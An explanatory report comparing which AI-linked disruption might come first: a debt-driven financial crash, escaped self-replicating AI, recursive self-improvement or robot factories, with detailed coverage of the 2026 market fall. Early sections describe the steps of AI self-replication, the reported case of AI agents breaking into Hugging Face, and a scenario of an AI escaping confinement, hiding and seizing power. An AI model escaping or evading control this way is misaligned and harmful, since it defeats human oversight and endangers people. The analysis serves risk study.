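# Which AI disruption comes first: a financial crash, escaped self-replicating systems, or self-improvement and robot factories

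## The routes and what it means for one to come first

Artificial intelligence (AI), or the money invested in it, could cause serious and widespread disruption by several routes, including a financial crash, AI systems that escape and copy themselves, AI that speeds up its own development, and factories in which robots build more robots. The order in which they arrive matters for preparation. A government that expects a crash within two years would check who has lent money to data-centre builders, while one that expects escaped AI systems sooner would put that effort into computer security. Which route comes first depends on how bad an event must be to count and on what "first" means, so people who agree on the facts can still give different answers.

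The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new content. Most current models learn from data. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections inside the model and so largely determine its output. Weights are stored data, and anyone who has them and enough suitable computers can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts these open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An agent is software that carries out tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot responds to prompts (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards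 as AI agents advance*, 2026). A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

### The four routes

The crash begins with investors, who have bought shares in AI companies and lent money for data centres because they expect large revenue later. If they lower that expectation, prices fall. A correction is a fall of at least 10 percent in a share index from its recent high, the threshold in Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026). A bear market is a fall of at least 20 percent, usually measured at the daily close. Using closing prices can change whether a fall counts as a bear market. In late November 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 index was down 20 percent at one point during trading but closed about 17 percent below its October record, according to The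 Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026).

Falling share prices can also cause further falls. Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal analysis, describes a loop in which lower share prices make financing harder, so companies postpone data centres. Chipmakers, energy companies and equipment suppliers lose orders, and their lower revenue limits investment again. At worst, the loop ends in a systemic financial crisis, in which failures spread between institutions and credit stops reaching households and firms.

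Self-replication means an AI system installing a copy of a model on another computer without human help. The system has to obtain the model's weights, find a machine with enough memory and processing power, gain access to it, transfer the files and start the copy running. An administrator who finds a single copy can delete it. The larger worry is a self-sustaining population of copies that is outside anyone's control and gains computers at least as fast as it loses them. If defenders shut down a tenth of the copies every week, the rest would have to replace them at the same rate.

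Such a population would be a case of loss of control, but whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines it as a situation in which people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more strictly, as systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this stricter definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, according to the Hindustan Times. His example was the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers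 share models. This arguably meets the Panel's definition, but it doesn't meet the stricter one because people stopped the agents. The Panel's definition is more useful for a comparison with financial crashes because it includes episodes that end.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. This route ranges from AI writing code for human researchers to AI doing the research without them. A laboratory can automate much of this work without progress becoming explosive. Faster coding does not speed up research proportionally if researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish or for computers to run them on, so the share of code that AI writes is a weak measure of how much faster research moves overall. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA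 Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists both self-replication and self-improvement among the possible sources of loss of control, so both routes can lead to that outcome.

Robot factories are the physical counterpart of self-improvement. If automated factories could build more automated factories and the robots inside them, physical output could accelerate rapidly, which writers on the subject call an industrial explosion. The important quantity is the time output takes to double, *T*. If *T* is constant, output after *t* years is 2^(*t*/*T*) times its starting level, so a doubling time of two years gives a 32-fold increase in a decade. The formula assumes that everything the factories need doubles as well, including mines, power stations and chip plants.

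### Three levels of severity

Each route can produce events ranging from minor to catastrophic, so the comparison has to be between events of roughly equal severity. The table lists an early sign, a serious event and a society-wide disruption for each route.

| Route | Early sign | Serious event | Society-wide disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | A correction | A bear market together with a recession (a broad fall in output and employment) | A systemic financial crisis |
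| Self-replication | An AI system copies itself in a test | An unauthorised copy runs at large | A self-sustaining population |
| Self-improvement | AI writes most of a frontier laboratory's code | AI doubles the pace of progress, and the doubling lasts | Progress continues without human researchers |
| Robot factories | Highly automated plants | Plants run without line workers | Factories build factories |

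The 10 and 20 percent thresholds are standard market practice. The others are conventions for comparison and could reasonably be different. It is more important to compare entries in the same column. Corrections are frequent. The one Bloomberg reported was the Nasdaq-100's third of 2026, and the index was still up 11 percent for the year. Comparing a correction with a self-sustaining population of escaped systems therefore decides in advance that the financial route comes first.

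The entries in each column are also only roughly comparable. A systemic crisis is itself a harm, because people lose jobs and savings, whereas research without human researchers is a capability, placed in the last column because of a prediction about what would follow. Factories that build factories might make most people richer. A route also doesn't have to pass through its levels in order. For example, an unauthorised copy could run at large without anyone having first seen self-replication in a test.

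Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have built a comparable scale for loss of control alone. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, place 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
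- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and the outcome they name is human extinction.

They use economic impact as a stand-in for both axes and warn that the boundaries are inexact. Their top degree lies far above anything in the table. An extinction threshold would make a comparison with financial crashes pointless, because no crash would meet it. Their second axis is still useful, because lending normally resumes after even a severe financial crisis. A self-sustaining population replaces its losses by definition, so waiting would not end it.

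### Three meanings of "first"

Even at a fixed level of severity, a route can come first in three senses. It can start first, whether or not anyone knows. It can be the first to cause losses for people outside the companies concerned. Or it can be the first that people recognise, meaning that those able to respond agree on what is happening.

These dates can be far apart. Vincent Mortier, head of investment at the asset manager Amundi, is reported by Fakti.bg as saying that investors tend to learn they were in a bubble only after it bursts. Software can also go unnoticed. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, 2026, six days after the breach ended, according to dates in the Hindustan Times.

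An invented example shows how much the order can depend on this. Suppose that in March 2030 an agent installs a copy of its model on a rented server. The copies spread slowly and unnoticed until they disable several hospitals' computers in December 2032. Investigators identify the cause a month later. In June 2031, lenders begin to refuse new loans to data-centre builders. Suppliers fail and lay off their workers in February 2032, but economists do not agree that a recession is under way until July. In September 2031, a frontier laboratory's rate of progress doubles because of AI. The laboratory publishes its measurements in November and outside researchers confirm them at once, but nobody outside the industry suffers from the change until 2034.

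| Route in the invented example | Starts | Does damage | People recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | March 2030 | December 2032 | January 2033 |
| Crash | June 2031 | February 2032 | July 2032 |
| Self-improvement | September 2031 | 2034 | November 2031 |

The route that comes first depends on whether "first" means first to start, first to do damage or first to be recognised. If self-replication started first, a crash did damage first and people recognised self-improvement first, three forecasters could each have named a different route and been right.

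Which sense to use depends on the purpose. Someone trying to prevent a disruption needs the starting date, while a relief agency plans around the damage. Forecasting questions mostly have to use the date of recognition, because somebody must be able to check the outcome. This favours routes that can be tracked with public data. Exchanges publish share prices continuously, but nobody publishes a count of unauthorised model copies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. If crashes always seem to come first in the record, that could be partly because people measure them more closely.

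### Routes that are not alternatives

The four routes do not rule each other out. A crash leaves robot factories possible, and all four could happen within the same decade, so asking which comes first is different from asking which one happens. Competing risks, the branch of statistics that studies which of several possible events happens first, is commonly applied to causes of death, where one event does rule out the rest.

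The routes also differ in what they require. Factories that build factories probably need advanced AI, because machines would have to do the repairs, improvisation and planning that people now do, and manage mines and supply chains as well as assembly lines. If so, much of the self-improvement route may come before them. An AI system that copies itself needs skill with computers, a narrower requirement than the ability to do original research. A crash requires no advance in AI, only that investors change their minds, and disappointing AI would make it more likely. Because of such links, the arrival of one route can change another's hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet.

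One event can also belong to two routes. Russell remarked that loss-of-control events, so far confined to cyberspace, "could easily occur in financial markets". If escaped agents set off a market collapse, it would reasonably count as both an escape and a crash. Dating each route separately, at whatever level it has reached, avoids having to choose between them.

### An early attempt at an order

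Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, tried to put AI catastrophes in order well before the present generation of agents. They mainly argue that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of AI capability. They arrange scenarios in a grid, with one axis for the power of the AI, which they assume rises with time, and the other for the source of agency behind the disaster. That source can be human error or malice, the AI's own goals, the interaction of many agents, or no agent at all.

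Narrow AI, which is capable only in particular domains, is at the bottom of the capability axis. Its dangers include accidents in critical infrastructure, AI-assisted biological weapons, drone swarms and computer viruses that use some AI. One scenario is ransomware that pays people to install it on other machines and to improve it. The next level is what Turchin and Denkenberger call young AI, which is somewhat above human level and already improving itself. In their baseline timeline, it turns against its makers while still confined, escapes onto the internet and hides until it has enough power to take over. They expect it to choose crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, because it is short of time and still weak compared with what it could become. Mature AI, at the top, already governs the world and could destroy humanity by pursuing the wrong goal or by breaking down. Turchin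 and Denkenberger expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the point when one or more AIs gain global power.

Three of the four routes appear in this scheme. Escape appears twice, as a virus before self-improvement and as a hidden AI after it. The scheme places robots that replace human workers, and an automated economy that no longer needs people, near or just below human-level AI. A financial crash is missing because Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilisation.

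Their dates have held up less well than their categories. They took the dates from a 2017 survey of researchers that gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2061, and they left the exact timing and relative probability of each risk to others. The one interval they calculated depends heavily on its assumptions. They supposed that about 100 teams were working towards general AI, with their progress spaced evenly across a two-year range, which puts roughly seven days between one success and the next. From this they concluded that several systems might take off at once. The result would be very different if two teams were a year ahead of the rest.

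The Hugging Face breach also fits their baseline poorly, since no published account of it describes a prior stage of self-improvement, though they had allowed that some stages might be skipped. The broad order still holds. The UN Panel's preliminary report of July 2026, as summarised in Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, likewise expects agents that carry out real-world tasks in the near term and self-improving AI over a longer period.

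This order is based on the earliest date each route could start. The event itself may come much later or never. The earliest date for self-replication, self-improvement and robot factories depends on what AI can do, while the date for a crash depends on how much money investors have committed to AI and how much of it they borrowed.

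## A crash caused by disappointed expectations and debt

Investors in AI companies are mostly paying for expected future profits, so a share can lose much of its price in a week even if the company's current business has not changed. The harm to other people depends largely on borrowing. Investors who bought shares with their savings end up poorer when prices fall. If investors borrowed to buy shares, or companies borrowed to build data centres, the losses can also reach lenders and the people who rely on them for credit.

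### Why a small cut in expected growth causes a large fall

A simple formula for the price of a share shows how sensitive it is to expectations:

price = next year's dividend / (required return − growth)

The required return is what investors demand each year for holding the share, and growth is the annual rate at which they expect the dividend to rise indefinitely. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $2 next year, investors require 8 percent, and they expect growth of 6 percent. The price is 2 / (0.08 − 0.06), or $100. If they cut their growth forecast to 5 percent, the price falls by a third to 2 / 0.03, or about $67, although next year's dividend is still $2. For a company with expected growth of 2 percent, the same one-point cut lowers the price by only a seventh, from about $33 to $29.

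Interest rates affect share prices through the return investors require. When government bonds pay more, investors want a higher return from shares too. In the first example, raising the required return to 9 percent also cuts the price to $67. If both changes happen together, the price halves.

The formula assumes that a change in growth lasts forever, so it overstates the effect of a temporary one. If growth in the first example drops to 5 percent for five years and then returns to 6 percent, the price falls only to about $96. So a disappointing year or two shouldn't cause a crash unless investors start demanding a higher return or conclude that profits will be lower in the long run.

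They have several possible reasons to do so. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system, listed three groups of assumptions behind AI share prices in the Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. Companies must build the infrastructure, which takes chips, electricity and water. Customers must adopt AI widely at a price they find worthwhile. Outside investors must keep supplying money. Any of these could fail while AI itself keeps improving. Unexpectedly cheap AI could also be a problem. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) sees growing evidence that AI may need less investment than expected, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. That would be good for people who use AI and bad for companies that sell chips.

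Whether shares were too expensive in 2026 depends on the measure. In July, the Bank of England compared the prices of large US companies with their past earnings and with bond yields, and found that valuations were approaching levels last seen in the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in 2000. Valuations were still among the highest since 2007 when it left out the 30 shares most affected by AI. The same shares look much cheaper compared with expected earnings, though that is reassuring only if the earnings forecasts can be trusted. *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, stood at about 17 times expected earnings on December 1, its lowest ratio since 2023.

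### Borrowing for data centres

The largest builders of data centres are the hyperscalers, which the Bank of England lists as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They used to pay for most of their building with cash from their existing businesses. According to Realtid's *IMF*, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, could still argue in October 2025 that a fall in AI shares need not spread to the financial system, because the boom relied mainly on shareholders' money.

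That argument is much weaker now. Borrowing for advanced computing reached $680 billion by October 2026, more than five times the total for 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures in Schroeder's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026). It made up nearly a third of new borrowing by investment-grade companies outside finance, which lenders consider fairly safe, up from less than 6 percent three years earlier. The Federal Reserve puts outstanding publicly traded debt of this kind above $1.1 trillion, not counting private loans, according to 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026).

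Other totals are lower, at least partly because they cover fewer borrowers or a shorter period. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) gives a Bank of England figure of about $450 billion for AI debt issued in 2026 by the start of October. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that the hyperscalers alone were on course to issue more than $305 billion over the year.

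Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. A hyperscaler can promise to rent a data centre for many years, and a separate company can borrow against that promise to build it. The loan appears in the builder's accounts, but the hyperscaler has to pay the rent whether or not it still needs the building. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, seven large technology companies had over $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion in leases that had not started, compared with less than $1 trillion in ordinary debt. These commitments shouldn't all be counted as loans, since a company that signs an energy contract receives energy in return, but they limit how quickly the companies can cut spending if revenue disappoints.

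The debt may also outlast what it paid for. The Bank of England notes that most of the borrowing so far has terms of more than ten years and has gone into buildings and facilities, which can become outdated if they cannot support newer chips. The chips wear out or become outdated even faster, and JP Morgan estimates that AI companies may need more than $2 trillion to buy them over the next five years. The evidence on how fast chips lose value is mixed. Shortages have kept older chips in demand, which is good for lenders, but a sudden improvement in efficiency could make those chips worth much less.

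### Suppliers that invest in their own customers

Some of the money invested in AI also comes back to the investor as sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends all of it on that company's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and owns part of the laboratory. This can be a good investment if the laboratory's customers eventually pay enough to cover the chips. If they don't, the chipmaker loses a customer and its stake in the laboratory loses value at the same time.

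The IMF article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a review of 14 such deals since 2023. They exchanged about $300 billion in share purchases and $650 billion in debt for commitments of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, owns shares in Anthropic and has lent money to AI companies that buy its chips, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week*. It is also a major investor in CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres. Nvidia firmly denies creating false demand for its products, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Britská centrální banka varovala před riziky investic do AI pro finanční trhy*.

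Economists can reasonably disagree about whether the circle makes a crisis more likely. In November, the Federal Reserve argued that large, profitable companies may absorb losses that would otherwise bankrupt small ones and hurt their lenders, but also that the large companies' own exposure may be much bigger than their accounts suggest. Much depends on the size of the loss, since a rich partner can absorb the failure of one customer more easily than the failure of many at once.

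### From falling prices to a recession

Once prices start to fall, borrowing by investors can force more selling. Some funds promise twice the daily return of a group of shares. Such a fund might hold $200 of shares, bought with $100 from investors and $100 of borrowed money. If the shares fall by 10 percent, it holds $180 and still owes $100, which leaves $80 for investors. To keep doubling the daily return, it must hold twice that amount, or $160, so it has to sell $20 of shares that day. The Bank of England put US funds of this general type at around $200 billion in July, compared with about $15 trillion for share funds that do not borrow. The funds that borrow can therefore worsen a fall but probably can't cause a large one alone.

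Hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy and professional investors, matter more. According to IMF figures cited by Realtid, their share positions and borrowing against shares grew from 10 percent to around 15 percent of the output of advanced economies between 2024 and 2026. When a hedge fund loses money, its lenders can demand more collateral, and it may have to sell whatever it can. This happened on a small scale in July 2026 to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund with concentrated, heavily leveraged bets on AI.

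Losses then reach households through ordinary pension and index funds, which hold a lot of AI shares because AI companies make up slightly more than half of the value of the S&P 500. If people spend 3 cents less a year for every dollar of wealth they lose (an assumption for illustration), a $10 trillion fall in share values would cut yearly spending by $300 billion, or about 1 percent of US output.

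Lower investment can do as much damage, even without a collapse. If spending on data centres rises from $700 billion to $1 trillion in a year, it adds $300 billion to demand. If spending stays at $1 trillion the following year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it returns to $700 billion, it subtracts $300 billion from demand. Part of that loss would fall on the East Asian countries that export the chips and other hardware.

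Losses on AI could also spread through credit, because lenders who have lost money may charge other companies more or refuse them loans. Vamvakidis and Wu describe one way this could happen. Some investment funds have promised to lend to companies on demand, and in bad times many of those companies would borrow at once, leaving the funds short of cash for anyone else. Companies that cannot borrow cut jobs and investment, and the resulting recession causes more defaults. The recession becomes a systemic financial crisis if banks or other important lenders also start to fail.

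### What the official institutions warned of

Bank of England staff tried to quantify this sequence in July. In their scenario, investors lower their estimates of AI's productivity and profits, and US shares fall by 45 percent over six quarters. The extra interest companies pay over safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points, and UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit accounts for about half of the lost output and lower share prices for about 36 percent, which supports the view that debt matters more than the fall in shares.

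The Bank concluded that British banks would survive, because they had passed earlier stress tests that covered damage on this scale. However, the markets for US and British government bonds kept working in the scenario, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if they had not. The scenario is also a poor guide to the size of an American recession, because it measures the effect on Britain, whose share indices contain few AI companies.

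In October the IMF named forced selling, lost wealth and lower investment as the main ways a crash would do damage. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports that AI investment had been offsetting the economic damage from the war in the Middle East. The IMF was concerned that a fall in that investment would expose economies to the full damage. It also tested banks against a general downturn and found that those with 22 percent of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

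The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, focused on links between lenders and builders in its November 13 report. According to Mint, the largest US banking groups had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, the vehicles that finance them, and utilities. Newspapers gave more attention to a survey in which 20 of 23 respondents (87 percent) named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent in the spring. The survey is weak evidence about the chance of a crash because it was so small and some of those who named AI were worried about cyberattacks.

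Share prices had already dropped sharply by the time the Bank of England published its next *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on November 26. In July the Bank had said that modest amounts of outstanding debt were containing the risk. In November it said that AI financing was making stress increasingly likely to spread from one area to another, but found that little had spread so far. On the same day it announced lower capital requirements for British banks, by 0.3 percentage points according to Aktuálně.cz, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed a banking crisis was close.

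### The fall of October to December 2026

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years. Technology shares kept rising for a few weeks, and the Nasdaq-100 reached its record high on October 6, but selling began soon afterwards. According to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026), the companies under pressure from October onwards included neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which rent out computing power for AI and depend heavily on borrowed money.

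There were several pieces of bad news in November. Democrats won both houses of Congress after promising stricter AI regulation and slower data centre construction. On November 12 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after a personal scandal that also raised national security questions. Anthropic went public the following week at $83 a share. The shares rose 17 percent on their debut but were back near $83 by the close on Friday, November 20. The Nasdaq Composite fell 10 percent that week, its worst week since March 2020, and the S&P 500 closed in a correction.

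Nvidia reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23, and its shares soared, but the relief lasted about a day. On Wednesday, November 25, new figures showed US inflation at 3.8 percent, and the government announced new tariffs. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85. South Korea's main index, about half of which is made up of two memory-chip makers, lost 6 percent, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026).

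Bonds were a clearer warning sign than share prices that day. The yield on CoreWeave bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18 percent. The company would have to pay roughly that rate to borrow more, and few data centres could earn enough to justify it. The cost of insuring against default also reached records for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave, although Alphabet's may still be low in absolute terms.

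Also on November 25, the Nasdaq-100 briefly crossed the bear-market threshold, falling to about 24,900 points before closing near 26,047. The Irish Times described the Nasdaq as briefly "back" in a bear market, whereas CNA wrote that the fall would count only if it lasted until the close, which it did not. The S&P 500 never came close to the threshold. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers, had dropped more than 43 percent from its June record, a bear market by any convention.

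Prices then recovered quickly. The Nasdaq-100 closed at 27,523.77 on December 1, according to Trend.at's *US-Börsen* (2026), and Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery* reports how far the S&P 500 and Nvidia were from their records.

| | Worst point in November, compared with the October record | Close on December 1, compared with the October record |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | More than 20 percent below during trading | About 12 percent below |
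| S&P 500 | More than 11 percent below | 5.3 percent below |
| Nvidia shares | Nearly 50 percent below | About 34 percent below |

Anthropic's shares closed at $110.76 on December 1, a third above their offer price. The recovery stalled the next day, when the Nasdaq-100 fell 0.6 percent and Nvidia fell 3 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *S&P 500 Muted As Nvidia's Huang Triggers Rotation Out Of Tech*. JPMorgan set a 2027 target for the S&P 500 about 11 percent above its level at the time, while strategists at Kepler expected technology shares to be lower by the end of 2027.

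The timing suggests that doubts about financing did more than disappointing profits to cause the fall. Dell raised its forecasts for the third time in 2026, but its shares still fell 5.7 percent on November 25. Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG called Huang's return a sideshow and blamed higher interest rates, which in his view were undermining confidence in how companies pay for AI expansion. In the price formula, the required return seems to have risen, while expected growth may have changed much less. If so, the fall does not show what would happen if AI profits disappointed.

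### Whether the damage stays contained

The fall is an early sign on the severity table. A serious event requires both a bear market and a recession, and the US economy showed no sign of a recession in early December. It had grown at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the most recent quarter. Job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, the highest since May 2024, and manufacturing expanded in November for the eleventh straight month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

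The main argument that a crash would stay contained is that the biggest companies are strong. The hyperscalers have large existing businesses, and most have high credit ratings, so they could stop building and still pay their debts. Hank Smith, an investment manager at Haverford Trust, contrasts them with the dot-com companies, many of which had no profits or even revenue. Nvidia reported strong results during its leadership crisis. Demand for older chips also suggests that customers are using existing computing power, so it isn't sitting unused like an empty railway or cable network. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that major share indices were down only about 4 to 6 percent when the Bank measured over the past three months instead of from the October peak.

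This argument is good for Microsoft but weaker for CoreWeave. Smaller builders and the laboratories that still need outside money are the most likely to default, and the larger companies are their investors, suppliers and guarantors. High use of today's chips doesn't guarantee that the debt can be repaid, because the debt is paying for data centres that will open over the next few years. If laboratories are selling computing power below cost, some of the demand would disappear when investors stopped covering the losses.

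The US economy also depends uncomfortably on AI investment. The growth rate of 3.4 percent shows present strength, but AI investment produced part of that growth, and a crash would remove it. Governments and central banks have less room than usual to respond. Central banks normally cut interest rates when a crash threatens the economy, but with inflation at 3.8 percent, traders in early December saw a nearly 90 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates at its next meeting.

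The dot-com crash gives some idea of how large such a crash could be and how long it could take. The Nasdaq Composite lost about a third of its value in the five weeks after its peak in March 2000 and nearly four fifths by October 2002. But the US recession of 2001 was mild and lasted eight months, and the Federal Reserve softened it by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent that year. The 2026 market decline has so far been much smaller and has done little measurable damage to the wider economy, but a bad outcome could be worse than in 2001 if lenders bear more of the losses and interest rates stay high.

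The 2001 recession began a year after share prices peaked. The same delay after October 2026 would put the start of a recession in autumn 2027, so good economic figures in December 2026 are weak evidence that the danger has passed.

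## Crashes caused by job losses, automated trading and cyberattacks

AI could also cause a crash by working well. Companies might replace so many employees that household spending and loan repayments collapse. Investment funds that rely on similar models might all sell at the same moment. Criminals or hostile states might use AI to break into the systems through which banks pay each other. These scenarios differ widely in how capable the AI must be and how fast the crash would happen. Job losses would take a year or more to cause serious damage, while a trading collapse can be over in half an hour.

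### The displacement spiral

A displacement spiral is a supposed loop in which AI replaces workers, their spending falls, and firms cut costs with more AI. The best-known version is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which a small investment research firm published on February 22 with the investor Alap Shah. They wrote it as a memo from June 30, 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its high of October 2026. They call it a scenario and not a prediction. The events follow from each other like this:

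1. AI coding tools become good enough for companies to build software they used to rent. Software suppliers have to offer discounts, and they lose more revenue when customers with fewer employees cancel licences.
2. The threatened companies cut staff and spend part of the savings on AI.
3. AI agents that shop for consumers find the cheapest option every time, which ruins businesses that live off habit or fees, such as delivery apps and card networks.
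4. Professionals who lose their jobs take worse-paid work, and wages fall there too. One product manager goes from $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. People who still have jobs save more because they fear they are next.
5. Consumer spending drops, and companies that sell to consumers respond by buying more AI. The US is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.
6. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. Much of that money came from life insurers, whose regulators now demand more capital. Markets crash in November 2027.
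7. Professionals with excellent credit records struggle to pay their mortgages, and house prices fall in cities such as San Francisco.

In Citrini's scenario, the mortgage trouble has only begun by June 2028. If it gets worse, Citrini expects shares to fall by nearly as much as in the 2008 crisis, when they lost 57 percent.

In Citrini's scenario, nothing naturally stops this loop. Companies with falling sales invest less in an ordinary downturn, but here weak sales give them a stronger reason to buy AI, because it cuts their total costs. Citrini's example is a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million, which lowers the total from $105 million to $90 million. The loss of spending is large for the number of jobs involved because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. In the scenario,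 a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent, though the drop doesn't show for two or three quarters because people spend their savings.

On Monday, February 23, the first trading day after publication, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell 821 points, or less than 2 percent. DoorDash, the delivery company that is the essay's main example, fell 6.6 percent and the investment firm KKR fell 9 percent, according to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, agreed that the essay may have played a role but noted that investors were already nervous about tariffs and a possible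 attack on Iran.

The reaction is poor evidence for the spiral, since the essay contained no new facts. But it suggests that shares can fall because investors expect job losses. If so, a crash could come well before the job losses.

### Where the critics attack the spiral

Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a reply from a large trading firm, mainly disputes that companies would replace workers so fast. Job postings for software engineers were 11 percent higher in February than a year earlier, and the share of people who used AI at work every day looked stable. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Citadel also expects computing costs to slow this down, because companies that automated a lot of office work at once would bid up the price of computing until some tasks were cheaper for people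 to do.

How much this helps depends on how cheap AI is now. In Citrini's scenario, an agent does the $180,000 product manager's work for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. That cost would have to rise more than 75-fold before the manager was cheaper. But a subscription price probably understates the cost of running an agent all day. If the true cost were $50,000 a year, the manager would be cheaper after a rise of just over 3.6-fold.

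Citadel also disputes the step from lost wages to lower total spending. It argues that output can't boom while demand collapses, because in accounting terms everything produced counts as somebody's consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. This is a good objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households, but a weaker objection to the recession. If people spend less, the accounting doesn't determine whether somebody else will make up the difference. If nobody does, companies produce less and the accounts still balance at a lower level.

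Citadel replies that owners can spend or reinvest their profits, and governments can tax them. It says a lasting fall in demand would require, among other things, much faster AI adoption, almost total replacement of labour, very little new investment and no response from governments. Those conditions may be too strict, because a recession needs only a temporary shortfall in demand, and governments often act late.

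Krugman accepts that AI might destroy whole industries, as streaming destroyed video rental shops, but disputes that the lost wages would reduce total spending. Higher productivity lowers prices, so people who keep their jobs can buy more. He could not think of a case in which technology caused a general crisis by ruining an industry. The technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

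He makes an exception for cases where the people and companies that lose from AI carry a lot of debt, because they may have to cut spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but the later stages of Citrini's scenario are about indebted software companies and professionals with large mortgages. The disagreement is therefore about how much debt these borrowers carry and how quickly they would lose their incomes. If the same number of job losses were spread over fifteen years, most borrowers would have time to sell, refinance or retrain.

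AI could also lead to an outcome between Citrini's crisis and Citadel's optimism. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. A similar pause caused by AI could hurt workers badly for decades without a crash, because the economy as a whole would keep growing.

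### A worked example of lost wages

Suppose AI replaces 2 million workers who each earn $100,000 a year. Together they lose $200 billion in annual wages, of which they would have spent $140 billion after tax and saving. Their employers use half of the $200 billion to buy AI, as Citrini's example company does, and keep the other half as profit or pass it on in lower prices. The government pays each worker $10,000 in benefits, and the workers spend it all. The table compares a favourable case with an unfavourable one, using invented figures.

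| Change in yearly US spending | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lost their jobs | −$140 billion | −$140 billion |
| AI suppliers and their employees | +$60 billion | +$30 billion |
| Customers who pay lower prices | +$40 billion | 0 |
| Owners who receive higher profits | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |
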